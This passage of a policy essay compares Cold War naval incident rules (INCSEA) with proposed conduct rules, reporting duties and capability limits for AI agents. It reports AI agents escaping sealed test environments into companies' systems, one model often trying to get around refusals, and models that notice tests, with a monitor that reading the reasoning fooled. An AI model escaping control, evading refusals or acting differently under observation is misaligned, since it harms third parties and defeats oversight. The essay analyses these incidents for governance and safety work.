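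Advance notice is the least developed of the seven. The US government finalised a framework for testing advanced models' cyber abilities by early August, but it is voluntary and, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, will not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies are reluctant to announce tests of unreleased products, and operators who believe a test is sealed see no reason to warn anyone. Notice makes more sense when testers deliberately connect a model to the internet. The UK institute, for example, could warn PyPI and the main code-sharing sites beforehand and give them a number to call.

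There seems to be no standard message that an outsider can send to stop another company's agent. Many websites publish a small file called security.txt that gives an address for security reports. This helps an operator contact a site its agent has harmed, but it doesn't help the site contact the operator. Since August, Anthropic has run a monitor in its internal test environments that blocks attempts to get out, ends the task and alerts a human. A stop message from an outsider could trigger the same response.

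The operator's software should act on the stop signal, because the model may find a reason to ignore it. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that ending the whole run is better than refusing single actions. A safeguard from one of its products would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the research model's, and Mythos 5 often tried to get around a refusal with similar actions. Criminals could send false stop signals to disable legitimate agents, so a signal should pause the agent and alert a person, and it should count only if it comes from a system the agent is accessing.

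Operators have some direct contact with each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In July 2026, however, at least one important warning went through a supplier. Anthropic told Irregular, which says it told the other companies. This was possible only because the rivals had hired the same firm. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September would connect governments, which would still have to find the right engineer.

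Rivals can also examine each other's products. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's public models that summer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that two other OpenAI models were more vulnerable to simulated abuse. A company that publishes a result in its competitor's favour is probably testing honestly. But both companies chose models already on sale, while most of the incidents of 2026 involved models being tested before release.

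The nearest thing to regular review is the work of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Access has since improved. METR is to investigate the four Claude incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

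METR gets deeper access to the company it examines than either navy ever gave the other. But it examines one company at that company's invitation, whereas each side brings its own complaints to an INCSEA review. Operators have no established meeting where one can tell another that its agents keep doing something dangerous.

### What the law requires operators to report

Most disclosures in 2026 seem to have been voluntary. According to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data on 16 September, and explained how it would report such cases in future. Anthropic promised a similar process, with criteria for what it reports and when.

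Existing legal reporting duties fit these incidents badly. As enacted in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow, covering loss of control that injures or kills someone, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A stolen password and several hundred rows of customer data would probably not qualify.

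The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It also exempts testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to be sealed but leaked onto the internet does not fit clearly under either provision.

Under both laws the report goes to a government, whereas under INCSEA it goes to the other side, which in these cases would be the company whose system the agent entered.

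### Company A's agent enters company B's system

Suppose company A starts a capture-the-flag run in an environment an outside tester built. Under the rules, A and the tester would check before the run that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable. The prompt would list the machines the agent may access, and an engineer would be on duty. Anthropic now asks its own testers for most of this, but no general rule requires operators to do it.

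At one o'clock the agent fails to reach its target and finds that it can reach the internet. A's monitor should end the run and alert the engineer, and B should never hear of it. Anthropic's new monitor is built to do this. Before the summer, the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. The runs in its four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

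Suppose the monitor fails, and at two o'clock the agent guesses a weak password and enters B's customer database. The rules would require A's network to sign all outgoing traffic, so B's software could identify whose agent it is and send the stop signal, which would end the run. Today, someone at B would have to check the logs, and would find only an unfamiliar address.

By three o'clock A's engineer should have called B's contact point to explain when and how the agent got in, and what it read or changed. B confirms receipt, changes the password and starts checking for damage. A preserves its records and keeps its staff away from B's data until B has decided what to do with the copy. No comparable deadline applies today. Anthropic took three days in July, over a weekend. That seems quick by current standards, but its incidents had by then gone unnoticed for up to three months.

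By Wednesday afternoon A has told the tester, which suspends the environment and warns every other operator using it. Something similar happened in July, but it took days and nobody had a duty to do it. The warning matters because the same fault had already let Gemini into three companies in May. If anyone had noticed the fault then and warned others, at least some of the later incidents might not have happened.

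On Friday B, the victim, may face a legal deadline. If B holds personal data about people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. B can meet this deadline only because A called. A may not have to report anything to the authorities unless the case meets one of the narrow definitions of a serious incident.

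Within a week or two, A publishes an account of the incident, naming B only with B's consent. Anthropic published three days after notifying the organisations but later had to withdraw its mild verdict on the models, so an early report should be open to correction. At the next review, B or another operator with the same tester can ask A what it has changed.

### Rivals agree on what to disclose

The companies coordinated more closely over a different danger. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and exact dates. Both will move their own systems to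 newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

Three days earlier the government had urged organisations to speed up that change. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued the same day, has the support of eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rivals can evidently agree on the timing and wording of a warning when they face the same danger.

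The warning resembles an INCSEA notice of a missile firing that omits the location. The government and the two companies told everyone to change course but did not name the affected algorithms, because naming them would also have shown attackers where to look. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) calls the process messy and confusing. For days people speculated online that the encryption behind banking had failed, until the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They could have said this in the first announcement without helping attackers.

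Secrecy depended on the risk. In July Anthropic had published two other attacks on cryptographic algorithms, and its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. A code for operators could adopt the same test, making open publication the default and allowing delay only where disclosure would endanger people who have not had time to protect themselves.

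The case is weaker evidence about complaints between rivals. Neither company had harmed the other, and both came out of it looking capable and responsible. An operator's complaint that a competitor's agent had been in its database would be less welcome. The statement also describes contact with the US government in more detail than contact between the companies, so the government may have brought them together.

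### Where an agent differs from a crew

A Soviet captain could understand a rule, and he had reason to fear a collision because he would be aboard. A model has no such fear, and its operator has to train it to follow rules, with uneven results. When Anthropic re-created one of its faulty exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models also did so, Opus 5 in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

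Better training may explain the drop, but Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models have improved or have become better at noticing tests, according to XenoSpectrum. Noticing a test could make a model behave better or worse, since the newer models in Anthropic's exercise did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake.

INCSEA binds governments, which instruct and discipline their captains. Rules for agents should likewise bind operators, who can put controls outside the model to slow or stop it. These controls should respond to what an agent does and give little weight to its explanation. When an Anthropic monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about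 half.

Agents are also far more numerous than destroyers, but reviewing their incidents can still be practical if software does the sorting and people discuss the patterns. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further incidents. Such a search can still miss incidents if its coverage is incomplete. Anthropic's smaller scan in July had missed one because it left out some of the relevant transcripts.

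Speed is harder to deal with. Fifteen systems installed the malicious package in about an hour, which is less time than most companies need to find the right person to call. PyPI's security software removed it. Automatic stops have to limit the damage, and the direct line is for dealing with the incident afterwards. Responsibilities were divided similarly at sea, where a captain had seconds to turn and the admirals had until the next annual review to discuss the incident.

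The victims of an AI agent may not know it was there, whereas a ship's crew can photograph another ship's flag. The operator's own records can supply the missing evidence, as they did when Anthropic told organisations about intrusions they had missed. This works only if operators search their records and report what they find. It does not address criminals who run open-weight models, or states that act through companies they do not acknowledge, much as China can use fishing boats. INCSEA never covered pirates either. If responsible operators sign their agents' traffic, investigators at least have fewer suspects when an intrusion comes from unsigned traffic.

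The most serious objection is that operators could treat each other courteously and still be careless with third parties. Each navy kept to INCSEA partly because the other could harass its ships in return. The security company whose systems Mythos 5 entered had no part in the test and no way to retaliate.

INCSEA's 1973 protocol, which protects civilian ships from mock attacks, is a partial model. Operators could protect outsiders in the same way and let them use the operators' contact points. But an American trawler had the US Navy to complain on its behalf. A small company needs a regulator or a court to take up its complaint, and a right to compensation. After the Hugging Face breach, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Such pressure is likely to help a small company more than a code between operators would.

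## Can rules of conduct take the place of prohibitions on AI?

Rules of conduct work best when both sides would rather give way than collide. They help much less when each side could gain by secretly building something both have agreed not to build. Governments and AI companies face both problems, and supporters of conduct rules are often thinking of a different one than supporters of prohibitions are.

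### An encounter and a race

A small game theory model shows the difference by giving each side points for each outcome. The points are only illustrative, since nobody has measured what a collision or a lead in AI is worth to a government.

| What the two sides do | Points in an encounter | Points in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one goes ahead | 4 for that side, 1 for the other | 5 for that side, 0 for the other |
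| Both go ahead | 0 each | 1 each |

Two captains are on crossing courses, and each can keep clear or press on. A captain does best by pressing on if the other keeps clear, and by keeping clear if the other presses on. Without a rule, each has to guess what the other will do. If each presses on half the time, they collide in a quarter of their meetings and average 2 points.

A rule that sets which captain yields solves this problem. The captain who has to yield gets 1 point and would get 0 by pressing on. The other captain gets 4 and would get 3 by yielding too. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it needs no punishment. If each captain has to yield half the time, each averages 2.5 points and they never collide.

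INCSEA's duty on both ships to keep clear is harder to maintain than the crossing rule in the COLREGs, because a captain who expects the other ship to keep clear can raise the payoff from 3 points to 4 by pressing on. This may be one reason why INCSEA needed complaints and annual reviews as well as rules.

In the race, two companies or states each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous capability. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Assigning one side to hold back does not help, because that side would get 0 and could get 1 by racing. Both would prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 3 points each, to the 1 point each gets when both race, but a single promise will not bring it about.

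Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose the two sides face the same choice every round, and each holds back until it catches the other racing, then races forever. A cheater earns 5 points a round instead of 3 until the other side notices, and 1 point a round afterwards. Let d be the value today of a point in the next round, and k the number of rounds before the other side notices. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Cheating is worth 5(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) for the hidden rounds, plus d^k/(1 − d) for the rest. Restraint therefore holds if 3 is at least 5 − 4d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 0.5.

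If the other side notices cheating after one round, d has to be at least 0.5. If it takes four rounds, d has to be at least about 0.84, and for twelve, about 0.94. In each case, a point that arrives when the cheating is noticed must be worth at least half a point now. A company has little reason to hold back if it expects somebody to win the race for good before its cheating could be noticed.

A government can change this calculation for companies under its own laws. If it always catches a company that races and the penalty is more than 2 points, holding back is best whatever the rival does. If it catches only one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 20 points. No authority can impose such penalties on both the United States and China.

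An encounter can also turn into a race, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does. This happens if two navies send cheap drones, since a collision may then leave each with 2 points instead of 0, or if giving way means conceding a territorial claim and is worth −1 instead of 1. This fits the record of INCSEA and the agreements that copied it, which worked fairly well on the open ocean but badly off Crimea and near China's coast.

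### The case for putting conduct first

Shugart argues for rules of conduct partly because a rival would find it hard to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons. An observer cannot tell whether software or a distant pilot is steering a drone, so a navy could break the ban and claim that a person was in control. Shugart also points out that armed forces worldwide are turning to uncrewed systems. A ban would require them to give up much more than rules about signals and safe distances would.

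The proposals in CNAS (2024) go beyond rules of conduct. They include possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed craft and an agreement not to put nuclear weapons on any uncrewed craft. The second is a prohibition, though it would ban something few navies seem to want.

Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, calls a blanket ban on AI technologies "both unfeasible and unrealistic". Armed forces use AI to route supplies, plan missions and sort battlefield data as well as to identify targets, and a failure in any of these can do harm. Puscas gives the examples of a drone straying into a neighbour's airspace during a tense period and software mistaking civilian buses for military vehicles.

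Puscas adds that the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons cannot deal with all of these risks, whatever they produce. For example, the error that nearly led American forces to board the Chinese ship came from an analyst's chatbot, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered.

This is a strong argument against relying on one treaty, but a weaker one against prohibitions in general. Hardly anyone proposes to ban all AI, and a narrower ban may be feasible. Puscas also accepts that confidence-building measures cannot replace arms control treaties, and warns that states may apply the measures selectively, use them to deceive, or drop them when domestic politics change.

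One side can also benefit from adopting conduct rules alone. The experts in the exercise described by Breaking Defense wanted the United States to follow rules for drones even if China broke them. The model supports this for encounters, where yielding to an opponent who always presses on gives 1 point and colliding gives 0. In the race, holding back alone gives 0 points and joining in gives 1, so a government has no similar reason to disarm alone.

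### The case for prohibitions

Rules of conduct do not stop a dangerous build-up. INCSEA governed how Soviet captains behaved at sea but did not limit how many destroyers the Soviet Union could build. Similarly, two AI companies could digitally sign their agents' traffic and answer each other's complaints within an hour while still racing to build a system neither could control.

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, worry mainly that rules of conduct could take the place of a prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Advocates of a ban argue that governments already forbid some things that are technically possible, such as certain kinds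 of human genetic engineering.

Their best argument is that nobody wins the race. If the first company to build superintelligence cannot control it, racing alone may be worth 2 points instead of 5. Each side would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did, but might still race out of fear that the other would. Inspections would be easier to agree on, since each side would want to prove that it was holding back.

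Whether this describes the real race depends partly on what its leaders believe, and they seem undecided. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in a post of 30 November 2026 that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. President Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to keep the American lead.

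Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons worry about a different danger, that a machine will select a civilian as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest. Encounter rules protect armed forces from each other's mistakes, but they don't protect civilians, whose government may have no craft for the other side to fear.

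The 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently is a precedent for acting early, because states agreed to it before any army had used the weapons widely. But a blinding laser has one narrow purpose, while a drone that can pick its own target may differ from an ordinary one only in its software. After an attack, an investigator can establish that a drone killed somebody but may not be able to tell whether a person chose the victim.

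Other arms agreements of 1972 differed in whether compliance could be checked. In April, six weeks before INCSEA, the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built a large weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the convention did not detect the programme and that defectors eventually exposed it. In May the two superpowers signed limits on missiles and missile defences that satellites could check. The Soviets broke the limits on defences by building a large radar in Siberia, but American satellites found it in 1983 and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

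The Soviet Union cheated for years on the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could check, but largely kept to rules of conduct at sea, where crews could photograph violations. Its compliance with the missile limits fell somewhere in between. This is good evidence that detection matters, but weaker evidence that conduct rules work better than prohibitions, because the missile limits were also prohibitions of a sort and mostly held. A ban on dangerous AI could fail as the biological convention did or hold as the missile limits did, depending on what inspectors can see.

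### Limits on how capable AI may become

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders thought that trying to stop superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. By the autumn of 2026 a cap on AI's capability had become a serious proposal. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that people at The Curve, an October conference for AI executives, officials and non-profits, were discussing limits on how smart a language model may be. The issue had become more urgent partly because people were alarmed that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

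On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure such a limit. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a common threshold until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea in their post eight days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains its two principles. The first is that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a laboratory should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

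This combines a prohibition with a procedure for lifting it. It could appeal both to people who want a firm limit and to people who expect AI to keep advancing. OpenAI says it needs shared rules because cautious companies otherwise fall behind. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", a complaint the race model would predict.

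The post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If no one checks compliance, k could be very large, and without a set penalty, the only punishment is that everyone starts racing again. Altman and Brockman also do not mention a role for governments, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published detailed proposals for legislation on the same day.

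OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Engineers often use a closely related figure called loss, and a lower number is better for both. They take these measurements after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

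Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's essay on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but thinks loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit because it does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

The evidence for this is strong. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, including scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capability.

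| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is usually at least fairly capable, but that a model with a higher loss can also be very capable.

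Kaplan also objects that a company could easily cheat by adjusting its training so that the loss figure looks worse while the model stays just as strong, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

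OpenAI's measure has the same drawback as the fixed distances the Soviets proposed for ships. It is clear, but a company could satisfy it without becoming safer. Kaplan would add an overall capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures match the danger more closely but leave more room for argument about whether a company has crossed the line. The independent auditors he supports placing inside the laboratories are therefore an important part of the plan.

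Amodei has proposed a simpler rule. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This is closer to a rule of conduct than to a cap, since it lets a company build the model and regulates only what the company does with it. An auditor with access to the company's records could check the dates. Two weeks may be too short to discover much, but the rule is specific enough for other companies to copy.

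Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. In the race model, holding back alone is a mistake, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have paused because they care about more than their lead, or because they expect customers and governments to reward caution. These short pauses do not show that either company would hold back for years.

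### Did INCSEA depend on deterrence and arms limits?

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the missile agreements the day after INCSEA. A sceptic could argue that the navies behaved well only because their governments had also limited the more dangerous weapons, and because both feared nuclear war. If so, rules for AI agents would be of little use without limits on AI itself.

The evidence does not strongly support the idea that good conduct at sea depended on arms limits. The limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977, and their successor, signed in 1979, never took effect, yet the navies continued to behave correctly in the 1980s. Russian aircraft flew at the USS Donald Cook in 2014 and 2016, even though New START, a treaty limiting both countries' nuclear arsenals, was in force.

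But this is not a clean test, because some arms agreement was almost always in place. Both governments largely observed the missile limits until 1986 even though they were no longer bound by them, and the treaty on missile defences lasted until 2002. The years since 2023 would make a better test, because Russia suspended New START that February and, as Wasil and colleagues point out, the treaty was due to expire in 2026. However, the war in Ukraine, which began a year before the suspension, complicates this test too, and there is little public information about how the two navies now handle incidents. If they remain careful with each other while no treaty limits their nuclear forces, the sceptic's argument will look much weaker.

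Deterrence is harder to dismiss, because nuclear weapons may have been necessary for INCSEA to work. They were clearly not enough, since both sides had them in the 1960s while their ships were colliding. But fear of escalation was probably an important reason for signing, and in the model it makes a collision worse than giving way. Both countries had nuclear weapons the whole time they were following INCSEA, so its record cannot show how it would have worked without them.

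Greece and Turkey, which have no nuclear weapons of their own, agreed on rules for their military activities in the Aegean in 1988, but their fighter pilots went on intercepting each other for decades, sometimes fatally. This may be evidence that conduct rules work poorly without deterrence, but the two countries also disagree about who controls parts of the sea and air there, and that alone would be enough to explain the interceptions. A fair comparison would need two armed rivals with neither nuclear weapons nor a dispute over territory.

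*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could strike back after an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A government that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to let machines speed up its response.

This is the best reason to think that conduct rules need capability limits behind them. If AI helped one country find another's missile submarines, for example, the second country might hurry to automate its warning systems, and a code for encounters between drones would not reassure it. But the argument supports only a narrow limit, on AI that threatens a rival's ability to strike back, and gives little reason to limit chatbots or coding agents. Horowitz himself accepts that there is not yet enough evidence to test the theory. Outsiders could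 test it if they could learn what states decide about nuclear automation.

Companies have no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A company whose agent breaks into a rival's database risks a lawsuit and some embarrassment, so legal penalties would have to deter companies the way fear of war deterred navies at sea.

### Do conduct rules make dangerous closeness seem normal?

INCSEA accepted that Soviet ships would follow American carriers and set rules for how they did it. Someone who thinks the shadowing itself was dangerous could object that the agreement legitimized it. Rules that make each encounter feel safer may also lead commanders to arrange more encounters. If a rule halves the chance of an accident in each encounter but the number of encounters triples, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

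The history of INCSEA gives little support to this objection. Close contact was already routine before 1972, and the agreement banned some of its most dangerous forms. American forces sought out the Soviet fleet more often in the 1980s because of changes in policy and strategy, and there is no good evidence that the rules encouraged them to do so.

The fight in the Galwan Valley is a better example of the objection. The ban on firing may have made face-offs between Indian and Chinese soldiers seem manageable, until at least 24 men died in one. A conduct rule can therefore leave a dangerous practice in place, but this case doesn't establish that face-offs would have been rarer without the rule.

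For AI, agreed procedures could make hazardous tests feel routine. Anthropic resumed outside testing of its models' hacking abilities once it had new safety practices. Such practices are meant to allow this, but it is also how hazardous testing would start to become normal. OpenAI's plan carries a similar risk because its limits are supposed to loosen as safeguards improve. A company that wants to continue can usually find some improvement to report, and if it also judges whether that improvement is sufficient, each threshold could become a formality.

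Researchers could settle much of this by counting the encounters that go well as well as those that go badly. Navies never published such counts, but AI companies can produce them. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs, or roughly one in 47,000. If the company ran ten times as many tests under its new practices and found fewer than three incidents, the practices would clearly be worth having. If it found ten, each test would be less likely to cause an incident, but the total harm could still be greater, and the objection would have some merit.

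### Can outsiders see enough?

Both conduct rules and prohibitions depend on somebody noticing violations. An agent that enters another company's system leaves traces that the company could find, but these are often missed. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had noticed nothing.

Activity inside a laboratory is harder to see. Regulators used to have one fairly good sign of it, the amount of computing power needed for pretraining. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many laws on advanced AI assumed more capable models would come from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

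A later disclosure supports the warning. On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is far less than outsiders had estimated, and it is below the threshold in California's frontier AI law. A regulator who looked only at computing power could overlook some of the world's most capable models.

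Testing finished models is not a complete answer either. A capability limit requires measuring what models can do, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Inspectors inside the company can learn more, though they may not be able to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

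Verifying compliance is a serious problem for an AI agreement between rivals. A Soviet admiral could examine an American photograph and dispute it, but OpenAI would have to take METR's word about Anthropic, and a Chinese official would have to take the word of an American non-profit. Arms control has faced the same conflict between verification and secrecy. The United States once rejected a method of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect its companies' secrets. But the nuclear arms treaties let each side station inspectors at some of the other's sites, so even enemies can accept intrusive checks when they think the danger is great enough.

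Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside Anthropic with access like that of its own risk teams, check these figures and report incidents. Using several organisations makes it harder for the company to rely on one friendly auditor. But this is one company's plan, and it gives the evaluators no power over a company that refuses to take part.

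A trial could show whether such monitoring is good enough. A laboratory could hide a harmless but forbidden training run, or a staged break-in by an agent to a test system, and measure how long evaluators took to find it. The result would be an estimate of k in the model. If evaluators usually found the run within days, a capability limit would look realistic. If they missed it for a year, the limit would more closely resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments would do better to concentrate on conduct that leaves traces outside the laboratory.

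### Does a pledge of human control draw a line?

Chinese and American leaders have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. More recently, by the American account, they promised the same for military decisions that use AI. A prohibition, as defined at the start, is a rule whose violation is visible and clear-cut. These promises don't meet that definition, because nobody outside a command post can see whether a human made a decision there.

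The Soviet Perimeter system shows how long such uncertainty can last. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Decades after the Cold War, experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. American and Chinese officials today therefore have little chance of confirming how much each other's command systems leave to software.

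A human's presence helps when that person is willing to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted it and correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz warns that a future officer may trust an AI system too much to question it, especially early on, when people expect more from a technology than it can deliver. Developers would also have to use simulated data to train a system to detect nuclear attacks, since there are almost no real ones to learn from. A country could fulfil its pledge by keeping an officer at the desk, even if that officer approved whatever the system recommended.

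The pledge would be closer to a clear line if it specified which decision it covers, who must make it and the minimum that person must check. For example, two governments could agree that a named officer must approve each target after seeing evidence from a source that does not depend on the same AI system. Requiring a second source would have usefully tested the chatbot's report about the Chinese ship. The governments could also require a record of each approval and exchange the relevant records after an incident. However, a government could forge the records, and it would probably refuse to share those that exposed its intelligence sources.

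Even a vague promise has some value. France, Britain, the United States and China have said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. The more often they repeat this, the more embarrassing it would be to be caught breaking it, and officers who want to keep people involved can cite the promise to their superiors. The real test will come when keeping a person involved puts forces at a disadvantage, such as by delaying a ship's defence against missiles by a few seconds. The pledge will have changed armed forces' conduct if they accept that delay and write it into their orders, but not if they redefine the decision so that the machine can act first.
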